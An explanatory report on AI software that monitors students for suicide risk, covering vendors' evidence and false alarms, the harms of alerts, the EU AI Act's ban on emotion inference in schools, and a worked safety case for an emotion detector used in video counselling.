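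GoGuardian began by matching keywords. This produced thousands of irrelevant alerts, according to Axios' *Schools turn to AI to monitor students' mental health* (2018), because keyword matching cannot distinguish a threat from an essay on Macbeth. The company then added machine learning. GoGuardian states on its website that its Beacon product now analyses searches, email, social media and conversations with AI chatbots. In a product sheet, GoGuardian (2021) offered round-the-clock human review of alerts about "active planning" as an optional extra. Two districts with the same product could therefore have different protection against false alarms at night.

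In *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss (2025) examined the websites of 14 companies that sell such monitoring. Twelve offered it around the clock, including outside school, and four gave individual students a "wellness" or "risk" score. Only six described a team of human reviewers. O'Daffer and colleagues listed Gaggle among the companies without one, which conflicts with the newspapers' account. The newspapers are probably right, since they describe the review step in detail, but a district that relies on a vendor's website could make the same mistake, so it should require human review in the contract.

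### Alerts in Lawrence and Vancouver

The clearest public figures on false alarms come from Lawrence, Kansas. The Associated Press obtained the school district's records and found that Gaggle had sent it more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including more than 200 triggered by homework. In one photography class, Gaggle wrongly detected nudity, and students' pictures vanished from their school accounts. The district later adjusted the settings.

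So officials confirmed somewhat more than a third of the alerts. That is a high positive predictive value for a product that looks for rare events, and far higher than that of the suicide-prediction algorithms in the meta-analysis described earlier. The two figures are not directly comparable, however, because those algorithms had to predict suicidal behaviour, while a Lawrence official only had to decide that a message deserved attention. The officials could also have been wrong, for example if a student laughed off something she had meant.

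Such software needs very high specificity because it scans so much text. In a district whose students produce 500,000 searches, messages and document edits a day, software that wrongly flags one in 100,000 of them would raise five false alarms a day, or 900 in a 180-day school year. A vendor's claim of "99% accuracy" is almost useless to a school because it doesn't specify the rate of false alarms.

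In Vancouver, Gaggle flagged nearly 2,200 students in a year, about 10% of enrolment. At the district's arts school, it flagged about one in four. One student there was called to the principal's office over a short story with a mildly violent scene, and students at an arts school presumably write more stories like that.

Vancouver's contract cost $328,036 for three years, or about $5 per student per year. Bryan and Lurye put this at roughly the cost of one extra counsellor, which is not much for a district with some 22,000 students. Paying staff to respond to the alerts costs more. If each flagged student took one hour, the district would need 2,200 hours a year, more than one counsellor works in a school year. The Vancouver counsellor received three or four alerts a month, which sounds manageable but would be less so in a school where students already wait weeks for an appointment.

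Saving the flagged writing also creates a risk. When the reporters asked Vancouver for records about the software, the district accidentally gave them links that opened almost 3,500 unredacted student documents without a password. Students had written about depression, suicide, addiction, bullying and eating disorders. Gaggle has since changed the links to require a login after 72 hours. It leaves them open until then so that staff who get an alert on their phones at night can respond quickly. That aim is reasonable, but a one-time code sent to the same phone would take only seconds to enter and would keep strangers out.

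### Claims of lives saved

GoGuardian (2025) estimated that Beacon had prevented 18,623 students from physical harm since March 2020. Any such estimate depends on an assumption about what the students would have done without an alert. A count of serious alerts cannot distinguish the students who would have hurt themselves from those who would have told a friend or had no intention of acting.

The company also cited the Neosho district in Missouri, where it said youth suicide rates had once been 30 times the national average and there had since been no suicides in four years. This is weak evidence that the software helped. At the 2003 American rate for ages 15 to 19, which was 7.3 suicides per 100,000 a year, a district with 5,000 teenagers would average about 1.5 suicides in four years and have nearly a one in four chance of none. Districts also tend to look for help after an unusually bad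 period, and the next few years will usually be better with or without the software.

*A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*, a preprint, makes a stronger claim. It compared 65 counties with sustained Beacon use to 1,236 others, using a difference-in-differences design, which tests whether the gap between two groups changes after one of them adopts something. The two groups had similar suicide rates before the pandemic. In 2021 and 2022, the average rate was 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties, and the difference remained significant after adjustment for demographics and region.

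The two groups started out similar, which makes the result more credible, but the design assumes that they would have stayed similar without Beacon. The pandemic makes that doubtful, since counties differed in how long schools stayed closed and what they spent on counselling afterwards. Counties whose schools keep using Beacon for years may also be better organised in other ways.

The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. County figures include young people whose schools never used Beacon. If the product covered half of a county's young people and had no effect on the rest, suicides among those it covered would have to fall by about 53% to produce the reported difference. Few suicide-prevention measures come close to that. According to the preprint, "causal inferences are limited", but GoGuardian listed the finding under Beacon's "proven track record of helping save lives".

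Peer-reviewed research has not supplied the missing evidence. *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors* used school monitoring data from another company, Bark, to study which online risk factors precede suicide-related behaviour. Its findings can improve detection, but it did not test whether alerts help anyone. O'Daffer and colleagues found little research on efficacy across the industry.

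The research organisation RAND came to a similar view after interviewing school staff, health care providers, parents and advocates. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (Ayer, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2023), it found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. K-12 Dive reported that the interviews included cases in which the software identified a student at imminent risk whom the school's other programmes would have missed. Such interviews establish that these cases occur, but cannot show how often they occur or how many students the same software harmed.

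### A trial that could test the claim

A district that cannot install the software everywhere at once could randomly choose which schools get it first. Researchers would then compare those schools with the ones still waiting. Suicides are too rare to be the main outcome. At 7.3 deaths per 100,000 a year, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a 26% reduction would need about 5 million student-years, and more if it assigned whole schools rather than individual students, as this one would.

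Suicide attempts are much more common. *Evaluating the SOS suicide prevention program*, a 2007 study of a school programme called Signs of Suicide, cites surveys in which 5% to 10% of young people reported an attempt in the past year. At a rate of 7%, researchers could detect the same reduction with roughly 2,700 students in each group, again before allowing for the assignment of whole schools rather than individual students. Schools can take part in research like this, as they did in a randomised study in which Signs of Suicide reduced suicidal behaviour.

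Students would have to report suicide attempts in an anonymous survey that the software could not read, because those in monitored schools might otherwise hide more attempts than those in other schools. The trial should also count police visits and hospital admissions, and ask students whether they would tell an adult if they felt suicidal. A third group of schools could spend the same money and staff time on counselling. Without that group, a good result might show only that students benefit when adults give them more attention.

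### When the alert is wrong or never comes

Nobody has published how many students in crisis the software misses. It cannot monitor what a student writes from a personal account on a personal phone, and the Vancouver counsellor said that students find workarounds once they know the software is flagging them. Staff who receive no alerts about these students may assume they are fine.

A school can use its own records to roughly estimate the software's sensitivity, meaning the share of suicidal students it flags. The school would list the students whom counsellors, parents or hospitals identified as suicidal without help from the software, and check how many the software had flagged beforehand. If it had flagged 10 of 40, its sensitivity for such students would be about 25%. The estimate would be off if students who confide in adults write differently from those who don't, but it is better than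 no estimate.

False alarms can do serious harm when police become involved. In August 2023 Gaggle flagged a 13-year-old Tennessee girl who had made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans in a chat with friends who were teasing her. Police arrested her the same morning. According to her mother, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and she spent the night in a cell. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told Lurye that the school had not used the product as intended and that he wished it had been "a teachable moment".

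Patterson's defence is not good enough for a safety case. Tennessee had passed a law that year requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. The people who receive an alert about violence in a Tennessee school therefore have far less freedom to treat it as a lesson, and the developer has to judge the product's safety in that setting.

Human review of an alert protects students only if it finishes before anyone calls the police, or if the reviewer can call them off. *AI surveillance in schools raises safety and equity concerns* (Ray and Boitey, 2026) describes a 2025 case in Baltimore in which camera software mistook a student's bag of crisps for a possible weapon. A school officer reviewed the alert and found no threat, but the principal had already called the police, who pointed guns at the boy and handcuffed him.

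Alerts about suicide can also lead to children being hospitalised against their will. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. Some of these may have saved a life, but a lawyer quoted by Lurye said that many children remember involuntary examination as traumatic. The district would need to know how the children fared afterwards before counting the hospitalisations as successes.

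An accurate alert can also be harmful. Screenshots from Vancouver potentially outed at least six students to school officials after the students had written about being gay or transgender or about their gender identity. In Durham, North Carolina, an LGBTQ+ advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had led to a student being outed to an unsupportive family. The alert may have been right about the self-harm, but the school could have acted on it without outing the student. Staff need a rule on what to disclose, and they need it before the first alert arrives. Durham's board voted to stop using Gaggle in 2023, although most staff surveyed during the pilot had found it helpful.

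Some students respond to monitoring by writing or searching less. Zoe Reiland, a student in Owasso, Oklahoma, stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period. "I was too scared to be curious," she told Bryan and Lurye. In Lawrence, a student said Gaggle had flagged her when she edited a friend's college essay, because the essay contained the words "mental health". A student in distress who learns to avoid the phrase is harder for the software to detect, and perhaps harder for a friend or teacher to notice.

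Other students use the monitoring to ask for help. A former superintendent near Seattle described a middle school student, possibly a trafficking victim, who wrote messages knowing that a staff member would read them. That is a good argument for giving students an easy way to reach an adult through their laptops, such as a button, which wouldn't require scanning everyone else's private writing.

### Samaritans Radar and consent

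In October 2014, the British suicide-prevention charity Samaritans launched Radar, an app for Twitter users who worried about their friends. Subscribers got an email when someone they followed posted a phrase such as "hate myself" or "need someone to talk to". The people posting had not consented to this, and the app did not tell them. Critics pointed out that a stalker could subscribe as easily as a friend and would learn when the target was most vulnerable. The charity first replied that the posts were public, then offered an opt-out. It suspended the app nine days after the launch and never brought it back.

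School products send alerts to staff, which removes most of the stalking risk. But students have less choice than the Twitter users, who could make their accounts private or leave. When Zoe Reiland's father asked whether she could bring her own laptop to school, the district refused. It had used Gaggle for years, but he had not known until then. In Durham, a teacher promised confidentiality for an assignment about mental health, and Gaggle then alerted officials to what a student had disclosed. According to a classmate, the teacher did not know about the Gaggle pilot either.

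Some schools also scan public social media posts, much as Radar did. *Attitudes Toward School-Based Surveillance of Adolescents’ Social Media Activity* notes that they usually do this without students' explicit knowledge. High-school students and staff who tried a prototype in *Implementation Determinants and Outcomes of a Technology-Enabled Service Targeting Suicide Risk* saw advantages over their school's existing programme, but worries about private messages made them less enthusiastic.

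Telling students about monitoring will make some of them more guarded, so the software may find fewer crises. A school should still tell them, because secret monitoring works only until students hear about the first alert, and the school then loses the trust that might have led a student to see a counsellor.

### The Lawrence lawsuit

Nine current and former students sued the Lawrence district in August 2025. They argue that scanning their files violates the First Amendment's protection of speech and the press and the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. Several were student journalists. Administrators had agreed to exempt the journalists from monitoring to protect confidential sources, but the students allege that the district never honoured the exemption (Schneider, 2026, *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*).

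So far, the students have won a dispute about public records. The district switched from Gaggle to a similar product, ManagedMethods, without a board vote, then took months to answer student journalists' requests for documents about the change. Judge Kathryn Vratil found that the district had broken the state's open records law and had not acted in good faith. She later ordered it to pay more than $113,000 in legal fees. These rulings do not settle whether the monitoring is constitutional. The jury trial is due to start on 4 January 2027, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge orders Lawrence school district to pay attorney fees to students* (2026).

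The Children's Internet Protection Act requires schools that take certain federal funds to filter the web and monitor what minors do online. The district argues that it needs such software partly to comply with this law. But the law explicitly does not require schools to track the internet use of any identifiable person, as the software does when it sends an alert with a student's name.

The change of product may also have removed a safeguard. O'Daffer and colleagues found no mention of a human review team on ManagedMethods' website in 2024. If the company has no such team, Lawrence's staff now receive the algorithm's flags without anyone at the company checking them first.

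### Before a school signs

Newer products are promoted as doing more than flagging messages. *读懂孩子心理有什么好帮手？* (What can help adults understand a child's psychology?), a November 2026 article from People's Daily Online, introduces a Chinese AI model called Zizai. It opens with parents who notice that something is wrong with a teenager but don't know how to step in, and school psychologists who get students to talk without really reaching them. These problems are reasons to want such a product, but they don't show that it works. Showing that would require comparing the model's output with interviews by clinicians who hadn't seen it, then checking months later whether the children were doing better.

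Ray and Boitey want vendors to provide independent testing and published error rates before a school adopts their products. Those rates are hard to get at present. Companies keep them private, and Bryan and Lurye found that school officials believed the software had saved lives but did not track measures of whether it worked. A district can refuse to buy until it has these:

| Demand | What to ask for |
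|---|---|
| Alert volume | Alerts per 1,000 students per month in similar districts, by category and time of day |
| Share confirmed | The proportion that school staff judged real, who made that judgement, and separate figures for groups of students |
| Response times | Minutes from the student's writing to the first human reader, and from there to someone who can help, including at night and in the holidays |
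| Staff | Named people to answer alerts, with enough hours for the expected volume and cover when they are away |
| A rule for stopping | Limits agreed before purchase, and a named person who must switch the software off when the district passes them |

The staffing demand is the most likely to make the purchase fail. Benjamin Boudreaux, one of RAND's researchers, told the newspapers that more alerts will not improve suicide prevention in a school with too few counsellors. Yet a shortage of counsellors is a main reason schools buy the software, as RAND's researchers explain in an essay for Time. Owasso received close to 1,000 alerts in the 2023–24 school year, 168 of them for harassment. That same year, a nonbinary student there died by suicide after relentless bullying. A federal investigation later found that the district had shown "deliberate indifference" to some families' reports of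 sexual harassment, which the families had made directly to the school, not through the software.

A stopping rule needs numerical thresholds. For example, a district might suspend the software if staff confirm fewer than a quarter of its alerts over a term, or if urgent alerts go unread for more than an hour. A single wrongful arrest or outing of a student should be enough to suspend the software. The rule should also cover any replacement, so that a district cannot quietly switch to another product.

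## The European Union's ban on inferring emotions in education

The European Union bans schools from using software to infer emotions from a student's face, voice or movements, however accurate the software is, unless there is a medical or safety reason. American school districts can decide for themselves whether to buy such software. The EU ban is in Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It has applied since 2 February 2025 and also covers workplaces. Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that they added two bans on AI-generated sexual material and left the emotion ban unchanged.

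The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain each phrase of the ban and give examples. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

### Weak science and unequal power

Recital 44, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the Act's purposes, gives two main reasons for the ban. The first is that the science is weak, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even one person doesn't always express them the same way. The recital lists limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, which are three of the four criteria in Barrett and colleagues' 2019 review. The second reason is that schools and employers have power over the people whose emotions they would be reading, so a wrong reading can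 lead to unfair treatment, and even a correct one is intrusive.

Some commentators worry that the ban will lose its justification once the technology improves. The legal scholar Mateusz Kupiec replies in *Teaching without emotions* that the main reason for the ban is unequal power, and that even a perfectly accurate system would give the school a form of surveillance that pupils could hardly see or contest. The recital supports reading either inaccuracy or unequal power as the main reason. The Act sets no level of accuracy at which the ban stops applying, so excellent results would not exempt a developer's product unless lawmakers added such a threshold.

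### What the ban covers

The ban applies only when someone places the system on the EU market, puts it into service for this purpose, or uses it. Supplying it free of charge or offering it only online still counts. The ban on use applies to the school as an organisation, not to a teacher who follows its procedures. A school that switches on emotion detection in breach of the vendor's terms still breaks the law. The Act's exemption for open-source software doesn't cover banned practices, so a school could not avoid the ban by downloading a free model such as Kintsugi's.

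The Act exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also exempts product testing before sale, but not testing in real-world conditions. A university could probably study an emotion-sensing tutor it had built only for research. A company that tested an unreleased product on pupils during ordinary lessons could not rely on the testing exemption, even if it hid the scores from the teachers.

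The ban applies only if the system also infers emotions, a term that the European Commission reads broadly. Inferring anger still counts if the result is called an "angry attitude". Merely detecting a smile does not count, and neither does detecting a physical state such as pain or fatigue.

The ban applies only to inferences drawn from biometric data, which is data obtained by technically processing someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. These characteristics include the face, voice, gait, eye movements, heartbeat and typing rhythm, but the content of what someone types is not biometric.

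Article 5(1)(f) doesn't mention biometric data. The Commission took this condition from the Act's definition of an "emotion recognition system", to keep the ban consistent with the Act's other rules on emotion. A court could reject the condition and extend the ban to text analysis. A court could also narrow the ban. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that, under Recital 14, biometric data should be interpreted in the light of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which treats data as biometric only if it can identify someone. On that reading, the ban would not cover many products that analyse faces but can't identify people.

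Finally, the ban applies only to systems used in a workplace or an education institution. Education institutions can be public or private, teach students of any age, and teach online or in person. They usually have official accreditation and may issue certificates. The ban protects applicants as well as students.

The exception for medical or safety reasons is narrow. The Commission limits therapeutic use to medical devices with a CE mark, by which a manufacturer declares that its product meets EU requirements. Safety means protecting life or health, so preventing theft doesn't qualify. Even when the exception applies, the school must show an explicit need, limit how long it uses the system and on whom, and check whether something less intrusive would work. It may not reuse the data for anything else. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests getting a written expert opinion before using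 the system.

The European Commission sorts these examples, among others:

| Use | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A school infers students' interest and attention from biometric data | Banned | No medical or safety reason |
| A university reads applicants' emotions during admission tests | Banned | The ban protects applicants too |
| Examination software tracks where a student looks | Outside the ban | It infers no emotion |
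| The same software also detects anxiety | Banned | It now infers an emotion |
| Software infers emotion from the content of a text | Outside the ban | The words are not biometric data |
| A school monitors stress, burnout or general well-being | Banned | Well-being is not a medical reason |
| A CE-marked medical device used for therapy | Possibly allowed | The medical exception, if the use is necessary and proportionate |
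| A language app reads learners' emotions | Depends on who chose it | Banned if the school requires it, but not if people use it on their own |
| Trainee actors or teachers practise in a role-play | Allowed | The readings must not affect grades or certificates |

The guidelines also say that the medical exception may cover emotion recognition that helps autistic students. Glasses like Superpower Glass might therefore be lawful in a European school, although they would need a CE mark if the school called their use therapy. The glasses would read the faces of classmates and teachers, who have no medical need of their own. A school would have to explain why that intrusion was proportionate, perhaps by showing that the glasses kept no images and only the child saw the cues.

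Tutoring software is harder to classify. The Affective AutoTutor used the student's face and posture, so a school could not require it. A version that used only the conversation would be permitted, since the conversation is text. Detectors that use a log of pauses, wrong answers and requests for hints fall in between. Wrong answers are not biometric data, but a model that relies on the timing of each keystroke comes close to using typing rhythm, which the Commission counts as biometric data. A developer could reduce this risk by removing fine-grained timing from the model, and could then measure how much accuracy is lost.

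### A voice test in the school counsellor's office

A secondary school counsellor might want to record each pupil's first appointment and have software analyse the sound of the pupil's voice. The software would report "signs of depression" or "no signs of depression" to the counsellor, who would then decide what to do.

The condition about supply or use is met because the company places the software on the market and the school uses it. Having the counsellor make the final decision doesn't exempt the software, because the ban concerns the inference itself.

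Whether the software infers an emotion is the most doubtful point. Depression is a clinical condition, whereas the Act's examples of emotions are states such as sadness, anger and shame. The European Commission accepts that identifying whether someone is sick is not emotion recognition. A developer could therefore argue that its model detects an illness and never estimates how the pupil feels. But the Commission also states that a system intended to detect depression in an education institution "would remain prohibited", which makes sense only if such a system infers emotions. The developer's argument would be even weaker if the software also displayed a score for sadness.

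The Commission treats the sound of a voice as biometric data. If the developer changed the software to analyse only a transcript, the software would no longer meet this condition and the ban would not apply, even if the counsellor saw the same result. Software that analysed both the sound and the words would still meet the condition, because it would still use the voice.

The counsellor's office is part of the school, so the last of the basic conditions holds too. A hospital clinic could use the same software on the same pupil without breaking this ban. It is less clear whether the ban would apply if the clinic sent its own psychologist to see pupils at the school. The pupils would be the clinic's patients, but Recital 44 refers to situations "related to" education, which could include an appointment that the school arranged.

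That leaves the medical exception, for which the software would need a CE mark as a medical device. The CE mark would not be enough if the school tested everyone who came to the office, because the Commission wants limits on who is tested and for how long. The school would also have to explain why a less intrusive method could not serve the same purpose. One alternative is the PHQ-9, a nine-question questionnaire that a pupil can read and decline to answer. If the developer's model learned to predict PHQ-9 scores, the developer would struggle to show that the school needs to analyse pupils' voices instead of using the questionnaire.

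The guidelines are not entirely consistent here, since they list detecting depression among the medical uses of emotion recognition but exclude depression detectors in schools from the exception. The Commission was probably thinking of institutions that monitor their members, not a clinician treating one patient. If so, the best case for an exception would be a CE-marked device that a clinician prescribed for a particular pupil already in treatment, with the results kept out of the school's records. The counsellor's plan is very different from this, and the school should not go ahead with it.

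### Duties on products outside the ban

Emotion recognition in a hospital, a private therapist's practice or a shop is generally lawful, but the Act classes it as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of a smartwatch that uses heart rate and voice to tell its wearer that she is bored or sad. The watch is high-risk even if nobody else sees the result. A chatbot that only reads what its user types is not in this category, but one that also analyses her voice or face may be.

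A developer cannot avoid the high-risk classification by having a therapist check each score, because under the draft guidelines human oversight is one of the duties that apply to high-risk systems. Systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks can be exempt, but not if they profile people, and scoring a patient's emotions would usually be profiling. The final guidelines were due by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

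The Act's duties for high-risk systems overlap with the contents of a safety case. The developer must manage risks throughout the product's life, including those from foreseeable misuse, consider whether the product could harm people under 18, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Act does not require a single argument that connects the evidence to a claim of safety, so a developer could complete all the paperwork and still leave a clinic unsure why the product is safe there.

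The Act's data governance rules require training and testing data to be relevant, representative of the people and setting the product is for, and as free of errors as possible. The last requirement is strange for emotion labels, because when a speaker calls herself calm and three raters call her tense, the Act doesn't specify whose label is the error. Developers must also look for bias, and the amended Act lets them process sensitive data, such as health records, for this purpose if no other data will do. That could help a developer find out whether its model works less well for patients with schizophrenia.

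Human oversight means that the people using the system can understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, ignore its output and stop it. A clinic has to assign oversight to staff with the right training and authority. A therapist who sees only a red light marked "distress" would have little basis for deciding whether to ignore it.

These duties start later than lawmakers first planned:

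| From | Rule |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The ban on inferring emotions in education and at work |
| 2 August 2025 | Authorities can enforce the ban |
| 2 August 2026 | Organisations must tell people that they are using emotion recognition |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses listed in Annex III, including emotion recognition |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products that other EU laws regulate, such as many medical devices |

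The last two dates were originally 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first original deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. An emotion-sensing medical device may belong in both of the last two rows, and its developer would be wise to plan for December 2027. The Commission can also limit some of the AI Act's duties for medical devices where device law already gives equal protection.

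The delay leaves sixteen months in which a clinic must tell patients that software is reading their emotions, but the Act's rules on that software's data, accuracy and oversight do not yet apply. In the meantime, medical device law covers products with a medical purpose, but not mood-reading products sold for "wellness".

The delay is partly because the technical standards were late. Harmonised standards are European standards that the Commission has formally listed, and a developer who follows them is presumed to meet the matching legal duties. They matter for emotion recognition because, under the Act as adopted in 2024, a developer could certify its own system only if it applied these standards or equivalent official specifications. Otherwise an outside body had to check the system.

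Developers can build on existing standards. ISO 14971 covers risk management for medical devices, and IEC 62304 covers the life cycle of medical software. For AI in general, ISO/IEC 42001 describes a management system and ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on risk. In October 2025 the European standards bodies released a draft quality management standard for the AI Act, prEN 18286, for comment. These standards cover how a company should work, but they do not set a maximum error rate for a distress detector or specify what it should be tested against. A company could therefore follow all of them and still sell a detector whose output matches only its raters' judgments.

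### Telling people

Article 50(3) already requires an organisation that uses an emotion recognition system to inform everyone exposed to it, at the latest when they first encounter it, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains. Another firm, Covington, noted that, according to the European Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines, this includes children and the Act prescribes no particular format. The Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) followed in July.

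Kintsugi's selling point in the United States, that patients would not notice the software, would be a legal problem for any European clinic whose voice product counted as emotion recognition. The clinic would have to inform patients, which takes one sentence at the start of a call. This article does not give patients a right to refuse, though other laws may. Telling people about a banned use does not make it legal, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood points out, so a school that put up a notice about its attention-reading cameras would still be breaking the law.

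### Where the ban draws its lines

The best argument for a ban is that without one, each school would have to judge the vendor's evidence, test the product on its own pupils and make sure that refusing was a real option, and few schools have the staff for that. A pupil who disagrees with a score about her own feelings has no way to prove it wrong, and a ban spares her from having to try. It also prevents anything like the public attention scores in Hangzhou.

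The ban takes little account of how an emotion reading is used. It covers tutoring software that privately encourages a confused student as well as a classroom scoreboard that displays students' emotions. Yet a camera that reports sleepy-looking students to the head teacher might be allowed, because fatigue is a physical state rather than an emotion. The law could therefore forbid the less harmful product, the tutoring software, while allowing the camera.

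Defenders of the ban can answer that a school which installs cameras for a harmless tutor can later use the readings for something else. Kupiec raises the same concern about role-play exercises, where readings made for practice could later affect a student's standing. This risk is a good reason to be wary of a general exemption for tutoring, but it is a weaker objection to a tutor that runs entirely on the student's own device and stores nothing. Lawmakers could allow trials of such products without also permitting classroom cameras.

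The boundaries between states are also hard to apply. The Future of Privacy Forum complains that neither the Act nor the 2025 guidelines distinguish mood from emotion. The Commission's later draft on high-risk systems partly addresses this by treating a smartwatch "mood monitor" as inferring emotions. Fatigue is still hard to separate from emotion. A bored pupil and a tired one may both stare past the screen with drooping eyelids, and a developer could sell the same model as a boredom detector or a drowsiness detector. A regulator who suspected relabelling could ask what labels the model was trained on and whether anyone had tested it against a measure of sleepiness.

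The Act's definition of an emotion recognition system covers "emotions or intentions", but the ban mentions only emotions. Kupiec mistakenly writes that the ban explicitly covers both. The Dutch data protection authority interprets the ban as covering both, while the Future of Privacy Forum regards the question as open. The answer affects examination software that is said to detect an intention to cheat, and any system that is said to detect suicidal intent in a pupil's voice. A school using the voice system could also invoke the safety exception, but it would need evidence that the system detects real danger.

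The ban's largest gap is text. A school may not use a webcam to infer that a pupil is sad, but the ban does not stop it from scanning her messages for sadness. Because the scanning software uses no biometric data, it is not classed as high-risk for emotion recognition, and Article 50(3) does not require the school to tell her about it. Text-scanning software needs its own rules, because the American cases of arrests and outings show that monitoring text can do at least as much harm as misreading a face. There is a reasonable case for rules that stop short of a ban, since an adult can check the software's result against the message.

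### Enforcement and the Budapest Bank case

National authorities have been able to enforce the ban since 2 August 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and describes supervision as fragmented. Two countries could therefore treat the same product differently until the Court of Justice rules on it. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, stresses in *Prohibited practices* that each case needs its own assessment.

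The main precedent is a data protection case that predates the Act. Budapest Bank had used AI to analyse the voices on its customer service calls, including for signs of emotion. In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority found that this breached several principles of the GDPR, fined the bank 250 million forints (more than €600,000) and ordered it to stop analysing emotions. The authority held that the bank should have weighed its employees' interests separately, because their subordinate position made them vulnerable. Recital 44 of the Act includes a similar point about workers and students.

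The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the authority treated the voice recordings as ordinary personal data, not biometric data. The case could therefore help a pupil whose school scans her writing, since she would not have to show that her words were biometric data. She could argue that the school had no adequate legal basis, had not told her about the scanning, or had recorded something inaccurate about her. Kupiec thinks a school would find the inaccuracy argument very hard to answer, because nobody can verify an inner feeling. That goes a little too far, because a school could ask the pupil how she felt, but a school that stored a sadness score without asking her would have a poor defence.

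The case also shows that a system outside the ban can still break data protection law. Under the AI Act, a call centre may still analyse its customers' emotions if it tells them and, from December 2027, if the system meets the high-risk duties. But the Hungarian authority found that Budapest Bank had breached data protection law in analysing the emotions of customers as well as employees.

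## A worked safety case: an emotion detector for video counselling

Britain has no specific ban on detecting emotions in therapy, so a British counselling service has to decide for itself whether a product is safe enough for its clients. *Presenting Trustworthy Assurance*, guidance from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, gives the example of a company that has built software it claims can detect emotions. A healthcare provider wants to add the software to its video consultations to help counsellors understand how patients respond during a first assessment. But the company never tested the software on people who are likely to have a mental health problem, so it cannot claim that the software works on them. Neither the company nor the provider has asked patients whether they would accept it.

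The Institute advises the provider to set out what evidence it needs from the company and at what point it would abandon the project, and a safety case can include both.

### Claims a buyer can reject

The Alan Turing Institute calls its broader version of a safety case an assurance case. It has a goal instead of a top claim, and its sub-claims are replaced by property claims, which are about things the team did or built. Each property claim rests on evidence, with a link to the document itself where possible. The approach draws on Goal Structuring Notation, a way of diagramming such arguments that the University of York developed in the 1990s for industries such as nuclear power. Engineers had mostly used these arguments for technical and physical safety. *Applying argument-based assurance to AI-based digital mental health technologies* explains that the Institute extended them to ethical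 goals such as fairness.

Under this method, each claim is a reason the buyer may reject. The Institute imagines a therapy chatbot for service members returning from deployment. Its developers claim that it is an accessible alternative to a human therapist, and their evidence is that service members rated its avatar highly. The buyer can believe the ratings and still object that a friendly avatar does not make therapy accessible.

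A company selling an emotion detector might claim that it helps counsellors understand their clients better, and cite a survey in which counsellors agreed. The buyer should reject this evidence too, because counsellors misled by a confident score would give the same answer.

### The top claim

Suppose the buyer is an NHS service that assesses 5,000 new adult clients a year by video. The company's claim that its product "detects emotions" is too vague to test, so the service should first ask that the product report only whether the client was in severe distress during the call.

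The software analyses the client's face and voice for the first 40 minutes of a 50-minute assessment. The counsellor then records her own judgement of the client's distress. Only after that can the software display a prompt to ask about distress again. The top claim would read:

*The detector is acceptably safe for prompting a trained counsellor to ask an adult client again about distress, near the end of a first video assessment in this service, if the client has agreed to its use and the counsellor has already recorded her own judgement.*

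This wording rules out children, crisis lines, telephone calls and any use without a counsellor. If the service later wants to use the detector in follow-up sessions, it needs new evidence, because the counsellor will already know the client and may need prompts less.

The service also has to define "acceptably safe". A reasonable definition is that clients come to serious harm no more often than they would without the detector, and that the detector finds enough overlooked distress to justify the intrusion. The second condition is needed because a useless detector would expose clients to risk without helping them.

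Finally, the case needs a reference standard. A second clinician could interview each client later the same day, without seeing the detector's result or the counsellor's notes, and decide whether the client had been severely distressed. The clinician would use a fixed set of questions and a cut-off agreed in advance. This is the best check available, although it depends on what the client is willing to say.

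### Five hazards

| Hazard | Claim the service must support | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Missed distress | Counsellors stay as watchful as they were before | How often they ask about suicide, with and without the detector |
| False prompt | An unnecessary question does little harm | Clients' private ratings, and how many return for a second appointment |
| Counsellor anchored by the result | Counsellors do not abandon a correct judgement | Tests with deliberately wrong results |
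| Worse results for some groups | No group falls below an agreed minimum | Separate results, with enough cases in each group |
| Reuse of data | Nobody uses recordings or results for another purpose | Access logs, and an outside tester's attempts to recover deleted files |

Distress that the detector misses is harmful mainly if counsellors come to depend on it. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 clients are severely distressed, and counsellors notice 85 of them unaided. The detector has a sensitivity of 80%, so it finds 80, but counsellors would have noticed 75 of those anyway. If counsellors keep looking for distress themselves, they and the detector together find 90. If they rely on the detector alone, they find 80, five fewer than they did without it.

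On the same figures, and with a specificity of 90%, the detector would produce 90 false prompts per 1,000 clients, or 18 for each extra client found. Most false prompts would take only a minute to deal with. But a client who has just said she is fine may feel that the counsellor doesn't believe her, and an anxious counsellor might call a crisis team. The service should therefore forbid emergency referrals based on a prompt alone, and check its records to see whether staff follow the rule.

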